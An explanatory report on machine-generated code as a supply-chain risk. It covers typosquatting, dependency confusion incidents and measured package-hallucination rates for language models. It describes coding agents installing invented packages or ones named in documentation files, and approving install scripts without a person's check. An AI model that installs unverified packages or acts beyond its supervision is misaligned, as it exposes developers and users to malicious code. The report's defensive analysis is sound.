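# Machine-Generated Code as a Software Supply Chain Risk

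## What is a software supply chain, and where does machine-generated code enter it?

A software supply chain is everything used to produce a program and get it to its users: the code its developers write, the code they take from other people, the tools that turn both into a finished product, and the services that store and deliver the parts. The term comes from manufacturing. A carmaker that installs a supplier's faulty brakes ends up with faulty cars, and a company whose web shop uses a stranger's code to handle dates likewise takes on any bugs in that code.

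Programs borrow code in packages, which are named, versioned bundles that other programs can install and use. A registry is a public or private service that hosts packages. The two largest public registries are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) reports that registries of this kind host millions of packages. A program's dependencies are the packages it needs, either directly or through other packages.

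Language models entered this chain as assistants that proposed a line or a function for a developer to accept. Many now work as coding agents, which edit files and run commands, including install commands, with little supervision.

### From a request to a release

A shop owner might want a small Python script that fetches the day's exchange rates from a bank's website and updates the prices in a catalog. A developer writes the source code, the text that people read and edit. Fetching a web page properly involves encryption, redirects, timeouts and more, so the developer imports a package that already does it, such as the widely used `requests`. A file beside the source code lists `requests` and the script's other dependencies.

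The developer keeps all this under version control, a system (nearly always Git) that stores the past states of a project. Each saved change is a commit, which records the author's name, a date and a short message. On a shared project, developers usually submit their commits as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code.

The developer then runs a package manager, a program that fetches packages from a registry and puts them where the code can find them. Python uses pip, and JavaScript uses npm, which shares its name with the registry. Packages have dependencies of their own, so the package manager usually installs many more packages than the developer listed. When Willison (2026) tried a new pip feature on two packages, Datasette and LLM, the lockfile covering them and all their dependencies ran to 519 lines. A lockfile fixes the exact version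 of every dependency so that the next install fetches the same ones. Lockfiles have long been routine in JavaScript, but pip's support for installing from the standard Python lockfile is recent and still experimental, according to PyPA's *Announcement* of version 26.1.

A build then turns the source code and the installed packages into software that users can run, and a release publishes it under a version number. The shop owner's product may now contain forty lines written by the developer and many thousands written by strangers.

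Each software package should come with a license, which sets the terms on which its author lets others use the code. Some licenses require little more than credit, while a copyleft license requires derived works to be shared under the same terms. A package may also come with a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of its components. A digital signature lets a recipient check that a file came from the holder of a particular cryptographic key and has not changed since it was signed. Frameworks such as SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) define levels of trust for the record of a build.

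### What a package manager does with a name

When a developer runs an install command with a package name, the package manager sends that name to a registry. npm uses the public registry by default, according to its *registry* documentation. If the developer gives no version, npm by default installs the one tagged "latest". The package manager then reads the package's list of dependencies and repeats the lookup for each.

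Nothing in this exchange checks that the name is the one the developer needed. An npm package's name can include its owner's, in the form @owner/name, but npm's *About public packages* also describes unscoped packages, which a project refers to by name alone. Whoever holds that name supplies the code, and the holder can change. When an owner deletes a project from PyPI, any other user may take the name, according to PyPI's *Common questions*.

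Installing a package by the wrong name stops with an error and wastes a minute of the developer's time, unless somebody has registered that name, in which case the install succeeds and looks like any other. Slopsquatting, the practice of registering names that models invent or seem likely to invent, depends on the developer seeing no error.

### Why installing a package can run its code

Installing a Python package sometimes only copies files, but by default a pip install "involves running arbitrary code from distributions", according to pip's *Secure installs* page. This is because Python packages come in two forms. A wheel is a ready-built archive that pip unpacks into place. A source distribution contains the source code, and pip has to get a wheel built from it first.

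pip's *Build System Interface* page sets out how. Pip creates a temporary build environment and installs the build tools that the package's author has listed. It then calls the author's chosen build tool to generate the package's metadata (its name, version and dependencies) and to produce the wheel. Code under the author's control therefore runs on the developer's machine before the developer has imported anything. The documentation calls the build environment isolated, but the isolation only keeps the build's dependencies apart from the user's own. The code still has the user's permissions, and Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* gives the obvious example of what that allows: it can read the user's SSH keys, the files that open the door to other servers.

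Python's maintainers treat code execution during installation as a known property of the system. In July 2026, OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2026-3721* (2026) reported a flaw in pip that let a malicious package index place files anywhere on a user's disk. The advisory described the flaw as relevant mainly to people who had restricted their downloads to ready-built files, because installing a source distribution from an untrusted index already executes code.

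Installing a JavaScript package can also run code. An npm package can include lifecycle scripts, which the *Lifecycle scripts* page for Bun, a competing package manager, describes as arbitrary shell commands that run at set moments, such as just before or just after installation. Many have legitimate uses, like compiling a component for the user's operating system. For years npm ran them automatically. GitHub, which owns npm, explained in July 2026 that attackers liked this because they could steal credentials immediately instead of waiting for someone to run the package.

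That same month, npm changed its default so that, from version 12 of the client, a dependency's install scripts do not run unless the project allows them, as announced in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes how a developer lists the scripts awaiting approval, approves the ones that look trustworthy, and commits the resulting allowlist with the code. For anyone who has upgraded and kept the defaults, npm install no longer runs strangers' scripts without the project's approval.

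Malicious code that does not run at install can still run when a program imports the package. The Handbook cites a compromise of the Python package lightning in which the attackers' code started this way. The new default removes the danger only from packages that are installed but never used.

### Who can publish

Anyone with an account can publish to either registry. PyPI requires a verified email address and two-factor login, which adds a second proof of identity to the password. It refuses package names that clash with Python's standard library, are too similar to an existing project's, or have been banned by its administrators. More recently, it began rejecting disposable email addresses. None of these checks involves a person reading the code. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, any user may upload at their own risk, and the maintainers do not screen uploads beforehand for copyright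 or other infringement. They do remove malware, spam and empty packages that merely occupy a name.

There are good reasons for such openness. pypackaging-native's *PyPI's author-led social model and its limitations* points out that authors can release what they want when they want, so users get new versions quickly and authors get fast feedback. The registries for R and Ruby work in roughly the same way. By contrast, Linux distributions typically have a central team that sets and enforces packaging policies, and a new version may take weeks to years to reach Debian users.

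Having people review everything would also take a huge amount of work. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million new files in its review of the year. It has one full-time safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, who works with a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. They handled 66% of the more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 within four hours and 92% within a day, but those times are counted only from when somebody files a report.

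npm now automatically scans each newly submitted package for malware before anyone can install it (GitHub, *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, 2026). The scan typically takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for manual review. For npm, "no prior review" therefore means no routine review by a person.

It is uncertain how much the scan will catch. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the move but predicts that it will stop crude malware and miss most of the rest. The post argues that GitHub was already scanning every package version after publication and still missed plenty of malware, and that five minutes is too short to observe a package's behavior thoroughly. A further objection, which applies directly to machine-generated code, is that the danger sometimes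 lies in a package's name and what people expect to find under it, which reading the code cannot reveal. The post is a skeptic's forecast, and GitHub's announcement gives no catch rate to compare it with.

### Where a model now acts

Nobody has measured the share of all new code that models write, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes, and the published figures count different things. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). That figure covers only Google's code, which human developers review after the AI generates it, as The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* notes. GitHub counts pull requests, and agents started more than 40% of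 those on its platform in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. A pull request can change one line or ten thousand, so this figure measures how often agents propose changes, not how much of the code they write.

When a coding agent writes the exchange-rate script, the model names the packages, and it can do so from patterns in its training text without looking anything up. Sometimes it produces a name that does not exist in the registry, an error researchers call package hallucination. It also picks the versions or leaves them out, in which case the package manager installs the latest ones.

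A model also sometimes writes code that a developer would once have imported. It might write thirty lines to read a table of rates instead of using a package. Those lines never appear in the dependency list or the lockfile, whatever their origin. It is hard to establish how often models do this. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by the vendor DesignVerse that unmanaged agents used firms' own existing code less than 60% of the time on legacy systems. That figure comes from a vendor and covers in-house code, so it is at best weak evidence about public packages.

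The agent then runs the install command. It may also write instructions that other agents will follow, such as a setup guide or a file that the next agent reads when it opens the project. A wrong package name in such a file remains after the session ends. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* described agents inside corporate networks that had installed packages named in documentation files.

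A developer who copies a suggestion from a chat window, by contrast, has a chance to check it before running it. Spracklen and colleagues regard a reply that contains a ready-made install command as the most dangerous kind, since the user only has to run it. But the user may still find the package name odd, open the registry page and see that the package appeared two days ago. Many people skip this check, especially under deadline or when they are building an application from a model's suggestions without reading the code.

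When an agent installs a package unasked, the developer has no chance to check it first unless someone has added a pause for that. If the package name does not exist, the error message goes to the agent, which may try another name. If it does exist, the developer may first learn of the new dependency when reading the pull request, by which time the package's code may already have run. The approval step in npm 12 helps only if a person controls it, since approving a script takes one command and a line in a project file, and coding agents can routinely run commands and edit files.

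This small job can go wrong in four ways. The agent may install the wrong package. The project may lose the record of authorship, because the commit carries the developer's name and nobody can tell later which lines a model wrote. The generated lines may reproduce somebody's code without meeting its license terms. Finally, an accurate record may lack the information someone needs. For example, the SBOM correctly lists `requests` and its version number, but the shop owner wants to know whether anyone ever read the thirty lines next to it.

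## How did attackers exploit package names before code models?

Long before models began inventing package names, attackers had two ways to make developers install the wrong package. Both exploit name resolution, the package manager's lookup of a name in a registry. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name close to that of a real package and waits for a developer to request it by mistake. In dependency confusion, the developer requests the right name, but the package manager fetches an attacker's public package instead of the private one with the same name.

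### Names that are nearly right

Typosquatting can exploit a typing error, such as `experss` for `express`, or a developer's mistaken memory of what a package is called. The technology investor IQT looked at attacks on PyPI from 2017 to 2020 and concluded that attackers were exploiting both mistakes.

*Beyond Typosquatting* (Neupane, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) sorts package-name confusion into 13 categories. It draws on 1,232 attacks on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the registry for Ruby) that security firms, advisories, journalists or researchers had documented since 2016. Five members of the team labeled the same samples independently, compared their answers until they almost always agreed, and then divided up the remaining samples. One category covers names a single edit away from the original. Others cover adding a prefix (`python3-dateutil` for `dateutil`), switching between British and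 American spelling (`colourama` for `colorama`), and dropping the scope, the owner's part of an npm name (`cicada-render` for `@cicada/render`).

Eleven of the categories involve something other than a simple typing error, and by the researchers' count those eleven made up 82% of the attacks. However, 722 of the 1,232 attacks came from one RubyGems campaign, which produced names in bulk by changing hyphens and underscores. Without that campaign, the share falls to 43%. Misremembered names are clearly a large part of the problem, but it is hard to say whether they account for more of it than typing errors do.

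The remaining category is small, but it is the closest to what models do now. In five attacks, the attackers combined familiar terms, such as the name of a well-known company or technology, into a package name that sounded real but didn't imitate any particular package.

Most packages with confusing names are probably harmless. Neupane and colleagues ran rules based on their categories over every npm package name as of April 2022, looking for little-used packages whose names resembled popular ones, and flagged 210,741. Lists of known malware contained 168 of these (0.08%), compared with 40 of 150,000 packages that the rules had not flagged (0.027%). Flagged packages were about three times as likely to be known malware, though some of the attacks used to develop the rules came from one of these lists, which probably inflates the difference slightly. Some lookalikes protect users. For example,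 somebody registered `loadsh` to keep attackers from using the name to imitate the popular package `lodash`.

### One name in two registries

Companies often keep their own packages in a private registry and take everything else from a public one. Checking both is convenient because projects automatically pick up new releases from either one, according to Microsoft's 2021 white paper on dependency confusion, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft sounds the alarm over new 'dependency confusion' attack technique*.

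Suppose the shop from the previous section has grown, and its developers keep their pricing rules in a private package, now at version 1.4.0. When one of them installs it, the package manager looks up the name in both the private and public registries and finds it only in the private one. Then a stranger publishes a public package with the same name and numbers it 99.0.0. At the next install or update, if the package manager picks the highest version, it installs the stranger's package.

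Choosing the highest version makes sense when both registries carry the same packages, because a higher number then means a newer release. It fails when they carry different packages under the same name. *PEP 766*, a Python Enhancement Proposal, notes that choosing by version gives the installer no way to prefer a registry the user trusts more.

*Investigating Package Related Security Threats in Software Registries* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2023) describes two places where the choice can happen. Sometimes the package manager consults several registries. pip does this if the user adds a second one with the `--extra-index-url` option, as Willison (2021) warned Python developers in *10th February 2021*. Other times, a company runs a server that merges private and public packages into a single list and offers the highest version to everyone who requests the package.

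An attack can also succeed when the package manager never compares a private version with a public one. If a new laptop isn't configured to use the private registry, npm falls back on the public one and installs whatever an attacker has registered there under the private package's name.

Alex Birsan, the security researcher who brought the attack to wide attention, told BleepingComputer that it differs from typosquatting because it "does not necessarily require any sort of manual input from the victim." An automated build can install the wrong package even when every name in its dependency list is correct.

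### Birsan's disclosure and the PyTorch incident

Birsan started in the summer of 2020 with internal PayPal code that a colleague, Justin Gardner, had found on GitHub. Its dependency list included public npm packages and others that were not on npm and so were probably private. Birsan published his own packages under the names that were missing from npm. Each package reported which machine had installed it, and he found that PayPal's computers were installing them.

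He then searched for other companies' private names and found many in JavaScript files on public websites, where build tools had left copies of dependency lists. By the time he published in February 2021, his packages had run inside more than 35 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft, Netflix, Tesla and Uber, as Threatpost reported. He earned more than $130,000, of which PayPal, Apple and Shopify paid $30,000 each. Most of the affected companies had over 1,000 employees, which Birsan attributed to large organizations using more internal packages.

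All of the companies had agreed to testing, through bounty programs or private arrangements. The demonstration showed that a stranger could run code inside well-defended networks. It gives little idea of how common the weakness was, because Birsan reported successes without a full count of the companies he tried. He gave both figures only for RubyGems, where he found private names belonging to eight organizations and got into four.

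Almost two years later, somebody used the same weakness against PyTorch, a popular machine learning framework. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions with the latest changes, depended on a package called torchtriton. The real torchtriton was in PyTorch's own package index, but the name was unregistered on PyPI until an outsider claimed it in December 2022. Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between December 25 and 30 got the outsider's package. SecurityWeek reported that users of the stable releases were unaffected.

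The package collected system information and files and sent them to an outside server. Its creator denied any malicious intent and reported deleting the data (Wiz, 2022). Even if that is true, the package took files from people who had not consented, so the incident counts as harm, unlike Birsan's tests. The creator did not need a leak to find the name torchtriton, because it was already in a public index.

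PyTorch explained in its announcement that "the PyPI index takes precedence," as quoted in *PyTorch Identifies Malicious Dependency in its Nightly Build* (Constantinescu, 2023). The maintainers renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder under that name on PyPI.

### How many are exposed

Apps built with CocoaPods, a package manager for Apple's platforms, often contain folders named after their dependencies, so anyone who downloads an app can read the names. In *Supply Chain Insecurity*, Schmidt, Gegenhuber and colleagues (2026) extracted these names from 9,212 iPhone apps and checked which were missing from the public CocoaPods registry. They found 9,866 unregistered names in 2,084 apps, or 22.6% of the sample. This percentage is an upper bound on the share of apps that an attacker could reach by registering the missing names, because a finished app does not show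 which registry its developers' computers check first.

To see how often the attack would work, the researchers examined 105 companies whose disclosure programs permitted such tests. Apps from 34 of them contained unregistered package names. The researchers published harmless packages under some of these names, and computers at nine companies, including Microsoft, installed them. Those nine were 9% of all the companies and about a quarter of those with an unregistered name. More companies may have been vulnerable, because the attack worked only if a developer updated dependencies during the test.

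Other figures are harder to interpret. RedHunt Labs' *Top Organizations on GitHub Vulnerable to Dependency Confusion Attacks* reports 72 unavailable packages among 12,212 JavaScript repositories with dependency lists, and 40 among 2,906 Python ones. An attacker can exploit an unavailable name only if some machine would install a public package under it, which this kind of scan cannot establish. The vendor OX Security announced that when an organization is at risk, 73% of its assets are vulnerable, but this figure does not show how many organizations are at risk.

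*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found 525 scoped names among the malicious packages it examined. A manual check of a sample confirmed several cases of dependency confusion, including packages aimed at IBM and the Indian delivery company Swiggy, but the paper does not estimate how many of the 525 were of this kind. Together, these studies show that the weakness persisted for years after Birsan's disclosure, but they do not give a rate for companies in general.

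### What has reduced the risk

Dependency confusion has fairly simple fixes. Three days after Birsan published, GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) advised companies to put their private packages under a scope, such as `@mycompany`, and to include in each project a file that ties the scope to the private registry. It also advised them to claim the same scope on the public registry, even if they never publish anything there. Only the scope's owner can publish under it, so a misconfigured computer then gets an error instead of a stranger's code.

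Toolmakers changed some defaults too. Azure Artifacts, Microsoft's private registry service, began blocking public versions of any package that a company had already published internally, a change announced in *Changes to Azure Artifacts Upstream Behavior* (Omokoh, 2021). Several developers complained below the announcement that their builds had broken, and one had spent an hour working out why. The Python tool Pipenv used to let users search several registries without specifying which package came from where. It has deprecated this in favor of tying a package to a named registry, according to Pipenv's *Package Indexes*.

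pip itself has been slower to change. A proposal to let registries declare which outside sources they trust, by Stufft (2023), in *PEP 708*, has only provisional acceptance, and one of the conditions is that PyPI implement it. In the meantime pip's documentation warns that using the extra-index option for private packages is unsafe.

Whether the fault lies with the tools or their users is a matter of dispute. Birsan blamed "vulnerabilities or design flaws" in build and installation tools. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalog of supply chain attacks put his disclosure down to the configuration of package managers, and CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* gives negligence as the closest root cause. The comparison by Schmidt and colleagues favors Birsan's view. They found npm, pip and CocoaPods open to the attack, while Rust's Cargo, Go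 modules and Java's Maven were not, because developers using those have to state where a private package comes from. A setting that every project must remember to add will be missing from some of them. (Java developers are not entirely safe, since Gu and colleagues found that Gradle, another tool that uses Maven's registry, was vulnerable.)

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the existing defenses for npm and similar tools all depend on configuration. Attackers are still looking for gaps. On May 28, 2026, somebody published 33 malicious npm packages, and another 12 the next day, under nine scopes that copied companies' internal ones. Many had the version number 100.100.100. According to Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026), the packages ran a script on installation that collected information about the machine,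 apparently to prepare for later attacks. npm removed the packages, and Microsoft does not say how many victims there were. The attacker could use those scopes only because nobody else held them on the public registry, a gap that GitHub had told companies to close five years earlier.

npm 12's default block on install scripts came two months too late to stop this one. Few legitimate packages should suffer from the block: *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites a finding that only 2.2% of npm packages declare install scripts.

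Typosquatting has no equivalent fix, because the package manager installs exactly what the developer asked for. SLSA (2024) suggests showing developers a package's download numbers and asking them to confirm their choice, but acknowledges that this does not scale and that tired or hurried people will make mistakes.

### A slip, a rule or an invention

Like both older attacks, slopsquatting ends with an attacker's package under a name that somebody requested. But the error has a different source, and that difference affects which defenses can work.

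| Attack | Source of the error | The name requested |
|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | A person mistypes or misremembers | Wrong, but close to a real package's name |
| Dependency confusion | A resolution rule or missing setting picks the public copy | Right, but also registered by an attacker |
| Slopsquatting | A model invents a package | Wrong, and possibly unlike any real package's name |

A registry can refuse new names that are too close to existing ones, and a company can reserve the names of its private packages. Neither measure helps much against an invented name that is unlike any existing name and that nobody owns.

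Humans also produce names of packages that do not exist. In July 2025 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, followed the official instructions for a database tool and got an error because they referred to a nonexistent package. *npx Confusion* (Eriksen, 2026) describes how he searched npm for similar mistakes and registered the missing names before an attacker could. He had claimed 14 names that month and a total of 128 by January 2026, which together drew 121,539 downloads. Three names accounted for 79% of the downloads, among them `cucumber-js`, which people were using instead of the correct name, `@cucumber/cucumber`.

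Security scanners and mirrors download each new release 60 to 100 times, which explains some of the smaller counts but not tens of thousands of downloads for a single name. npm's similarity check had rejected some of the names Eriksen tried but allowed these. His packages did no damage, and the download counts don't show whether a person or a coding agent installed them. They do show that a wrong name in written instructions can attract installs for months.

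In December 2025 Andrew Nesbitt, a developer who writes about package managers, argued that models could enable attacks that combine dependency confusion and slopsquatting. Private package names sometimes leak into the public code that models are trained on. A model might therefore suggest a name that looks invented but belongs to a real private package. A developer might then install a public package that an attacker had registered under that name. Nesbitt called this speculative and knew of no case.

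None appears to have come to light since. The May 2026 campaign copied private names, but Microsoft does not attribute those names to a model, and one of the accounts behind the campaign had published a package labeled as a bug bounty test under one of the same scopes in April 2024. Nesbitt also assumes that finding private names is slow work for an attacker, which is already untrue for some companies. Schmidt and colleagues used a script to extract thousands of candidate names from published apps.

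## How often do models name packages that do not exist, and do they repeat themselves?

Slopsquatting works only if an attacker can register a package name before a model suggests it to somebody, so models have to invent packages fairly often and repeat the same names. Researchers have measured both since 2024, and the invention rates they report for individual models range from 0.22% to 63%. Some models do invent far fewer packages than others, but part of that range comes from differences in what the researchers asked and how they counted.

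### How a model comes to invent a name

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After `pip install`, the likely continuation is a package name, so the model generates one the same way. It does not check PyPI unless it is connected to a tool that can.

For common jobs this works well, because names like `requests` appear often in the training text. Rarer jobs, such as reading files from an obscure laboratory instrument, appear less often. The training text may show how people tend to name such packages (the manufacturer, a hyphen, then a word like "client") without containing the right name. The model can then produce a name that is plausible in every part but belongs to no package. In Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, the cybersecurity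 researcher Joseph Spracklen explains that the first few tokens a model generates may not begin any real package name. The model has no way to indicate uncertainty at that point, so it finishes the name anyway.

Chance only partly explains why models invent package names. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found that very high temperatures greatly increased the rate of invented names. At its maximum temperature, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of the packages it named. But the rate for OpenAI's models rose only slightly between 0 and 1, the range that includes most default settings. Stopping models from picking unlikely tokens also raised the rate slightly. An earlier poster on the work, *Special Delivery!*, reports that invented names usually consist of the most probable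 tokens.

Models can often recognize these mistakes afterwards. When Spracklen's team gave four models a name and asked whether it was a valid Python package, three of them were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had invented themselves. So the models wrote invalid names despite having some information about whether those names were valid.

### How researchers count

In all the main studies, researchers give models a set of coding tasks, collect the package names from the answers, and look up each name in a registry. How they carry out each step can change the result by several percentage points.

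Collecting the names is difficult because a package's import name often differs from the name used to install it. For example, developers install the image library `Pillow` but write `import PIL`, so looking up `PIL` means checking the wrong name. Spracklen and colleagues therefore avoided import lines. They took names from install commands, which appeared in 7% of the output. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages would be useful for the original task.

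Python also comes with a standard library of modules, such as `os` and `math`, that nobody needs to install. These modules are not on PyPI, so a careless researcher may count them as invented packages. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mistake on results for eight small models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. It raised the Python hallucination rate from 24.7% to 32.3% under normal settings, and by as much as 9.4 percentage points under one of the other settings they tried.

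The lookup may treat a package published last month as invented, because its list of registered names goes out of date. It also counts an invented name as real if an attacker has already registered it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore describe their rates as a lower bound.

Finally, the hallucination rate depends on whether researchers count package references or whole answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers that each name four packages, and one of those answers contains two invented packages. The mention-level rate, which shows how far to trust a given name, is the share of all package references that are hallucinated, or 2 out of 40 (5%). The generation-level rate shows how often a request produces an invented package. It is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated package, or 1 out of 10 (10%).

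### The 2024 baseline

Most later work builds on a study that Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models on popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and on tasks that a model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models generated 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They named packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those references (19.7%) were to packages that did not exist. These nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names.

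On average, the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, while open models invented 21.7%. The paper gives 3.59% as the overall rate for GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the three, but its detailed tables show that this was the Python rate and that the JavaScript rate was 4.00%. The worst model, CodeLlama 7B, reached 26% in Python and 36% in JavaScript. All 16 models did worse on questions and packages that had become popular in the past year, which their training data was less likely to cover.

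Asking a model to list packages might lead it to name more than it otherwise would. The install commands offer a partial check, because models wrote those without being asked. In Python, GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.77% of the packages in its install commands, close to its overall rate. In JavaScript it invented 8.92%, more than double its overall rate, but that figure is based on only 930 references.

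Earlier tests by the security researcher Bar Lanyado found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4. Spracklen and colleagues found 5.76% and 4.05% for the same models in Python. The gaps are so large that a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked and how the results were counted.

### Do the same names come back?

To test for repetition, Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 random prompts that had led to an invented package, ten times each. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%, so most names recurred either every time or not at all. The name came back more than once in 58% of cases and exactly once in only about 3%. (The earlier poster gives slightly different figures, including 60% for names that returned within ten tries.)

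An attacker could not count on numbers this high in practice. All 500 prompts had already produced an invented name, so 43% overstates the chance that an ordinary request yields a repeatable one. The researchers also repeated each prompt word for word, whereas two developers with the same problem will probably describe it differently. In their main experiment, they asked for package lists at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model answer almost identically every time. If they kept that setting for this test, it would explain some of the perfect repetition.

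Different models mostly invented different names. 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model, even though the test included several models from the same families.

Few of the names looked like typing errors. The researchers measured edit distance, the number of characters one has to add, remove or replace to turn one name into another. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two edits of a real package, while 48.6% were six or more away. PyPI's rule against names too similar to existing ones would therefore miss most of them.

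### Five newer models

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (April 2026), Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The table shows the results. The Python and JavaScript columns give mention-level rates. Refusals include empty answers and answers without usable code.

| Model | Mention-level rate | Python | JavaScript | Generation-level rate | Refusals |
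|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

These numbers come from version 4 of the paper, published in November 2026. Earlier versions gave an incorrect range of 4.62 to 6.10% and an incorrect count of 127 names that all five models invented. Both figures have spread widely.

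The earlier versions had two main faults. They checked names against package lists from 2025, so they counted some packages that existed by April 2026 as inventions. They also mistook import names for package names, such as `PIL` for `Pillow`. For version 4, Churilov looked up the remaining candidates in the live registries with two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also compared each package's creation date with when the model named it.

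Churilov removed 296 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 1,394 hallucinated references, leaving 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were correct import names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, 44 were names that no registry would accept, 11 remained unclear, and one was a spelling variant of a real package. The other models' rates also fell by about a fifth.

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about level with the commercial models of 2024. The lowest rate is almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's in Python. Churilov also concludes that the gap between open and commercial models has closed, since DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, falls within the range of the others. The second conclusion looks solid for these five models. The comparison with 2024 is shakier because the two studies collected names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import lines,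 without asking the models to list packages, and got about 0.7 references per answer. Spracklen and colleagues' method yielded almost four. Listing packages and writing working code are different tasks, so the similar rates do not show that models failed to improve in two years.

The same difference may explain a reversal between the languages. In 2024, models did worse in JavaScript than in Python, but all five of Churilov's models did worse in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 points. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions more thoroughly than Python's, which mix several styles and often give a package and its module different names.

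Whether models do worse in JavaScript or Python seems to depend on the method as well as the year. Djire and colleagues asked models for package lists in 2026, and their pooled counts give hallucination rates of 28% for JavaScript and 25% for Python, although only four of their eight models did worse in JavaScript. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, read import lines and found Python worse for nine of 11 models. Reading import lines is more error-prone in Python, where module and package names often differ. Churilov corrected for about 1,157 common cases but acknowledges that rarer ones still count as hallucinations, so some of Python's higher rate could come from correct code.

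All five models are older than today's best, and none could look anything up while answering. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low.

### One model with the highest rate and the lowest

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention-level rate in the table and the lowest generation-level rate. Its 982 hallucinated references were 5.02% of all its package references, which implies a total of about 19,600. Its generation-level rate was 2.15%, meaning that about 860 of its 39,969 answers contained an invented package.

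Refusals explain much of the contrast. GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51% of the prompts, or about 12,600. A refusal contains no packages but still counts as an answer, so it lowers the generation-level rate. Without the refusals, about 860 of 27,400 answers (3.1%) contained an invented package. On that basis, the model drops from first place to third, behind Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

GPT-5.4-mini also named fewer packages per usable answer, about 0.7 compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave it fewer chances to get one wrong. To save money, Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with the least reasoning it allows, so neither rate reflects the model's best performance.

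This model ranks last by the mention-level rate but first by the generation-level rate, partly because it so often gave no usable answer. Any comparison of models needs both rates and how often each model refused.

### The names that all five models invent

Churilov measured the overlap between two models' invented package names by dividing the number of names they shared by the number of distinct names the two produced. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap of any pair, sharing 344 of 1,005 names (0.342). The average was 0.219. Coming from the same company made little difference, as the two Claude models scored 0.176, one of the lowest results.

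All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These names are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study, but they account for 2,699 (42%) of the models' 6,363 hallucinated references. The old figure of 127 was a miscount of the old data, which contained 139.

When invented names are weighted by how often they appear, a short list accounts for much of the risk, and an attacker who registered one name from it could reach users of models from four companies. The 2024 finding that 81% of invented names came from only one model each suggested an endless list with little overlap between models. But that figure counts distinct names, so a name that appeared once has the same weight as one that appeared fifty times. A registry that reserved the names on the short list would remove a large share of the risk in this test.

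Attackers cannot register some of the 104 names. Four are npm names such as `@ember/service`, which appears in correct code for the web framework Ember but is not an installable package. The `@ember` scope belongs to Ember's developers, so only they can publish under it. The security company Socket judged the other 12 npm names registrable. For PyPI, the registry's security team reported that 41 names on Churilov's earlier list were registrable, and there is no updated figure. Churilov also found that somebody registered about 1% of all the invented names within six months.

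### Smaller models and harder questions

Small open models, which many people run on their own computers for privacy or to save money, do much worse. The eight that Djire and colleagues tested had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Their mention-level rates ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which reached 63.1% in the programming language Rust. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower.

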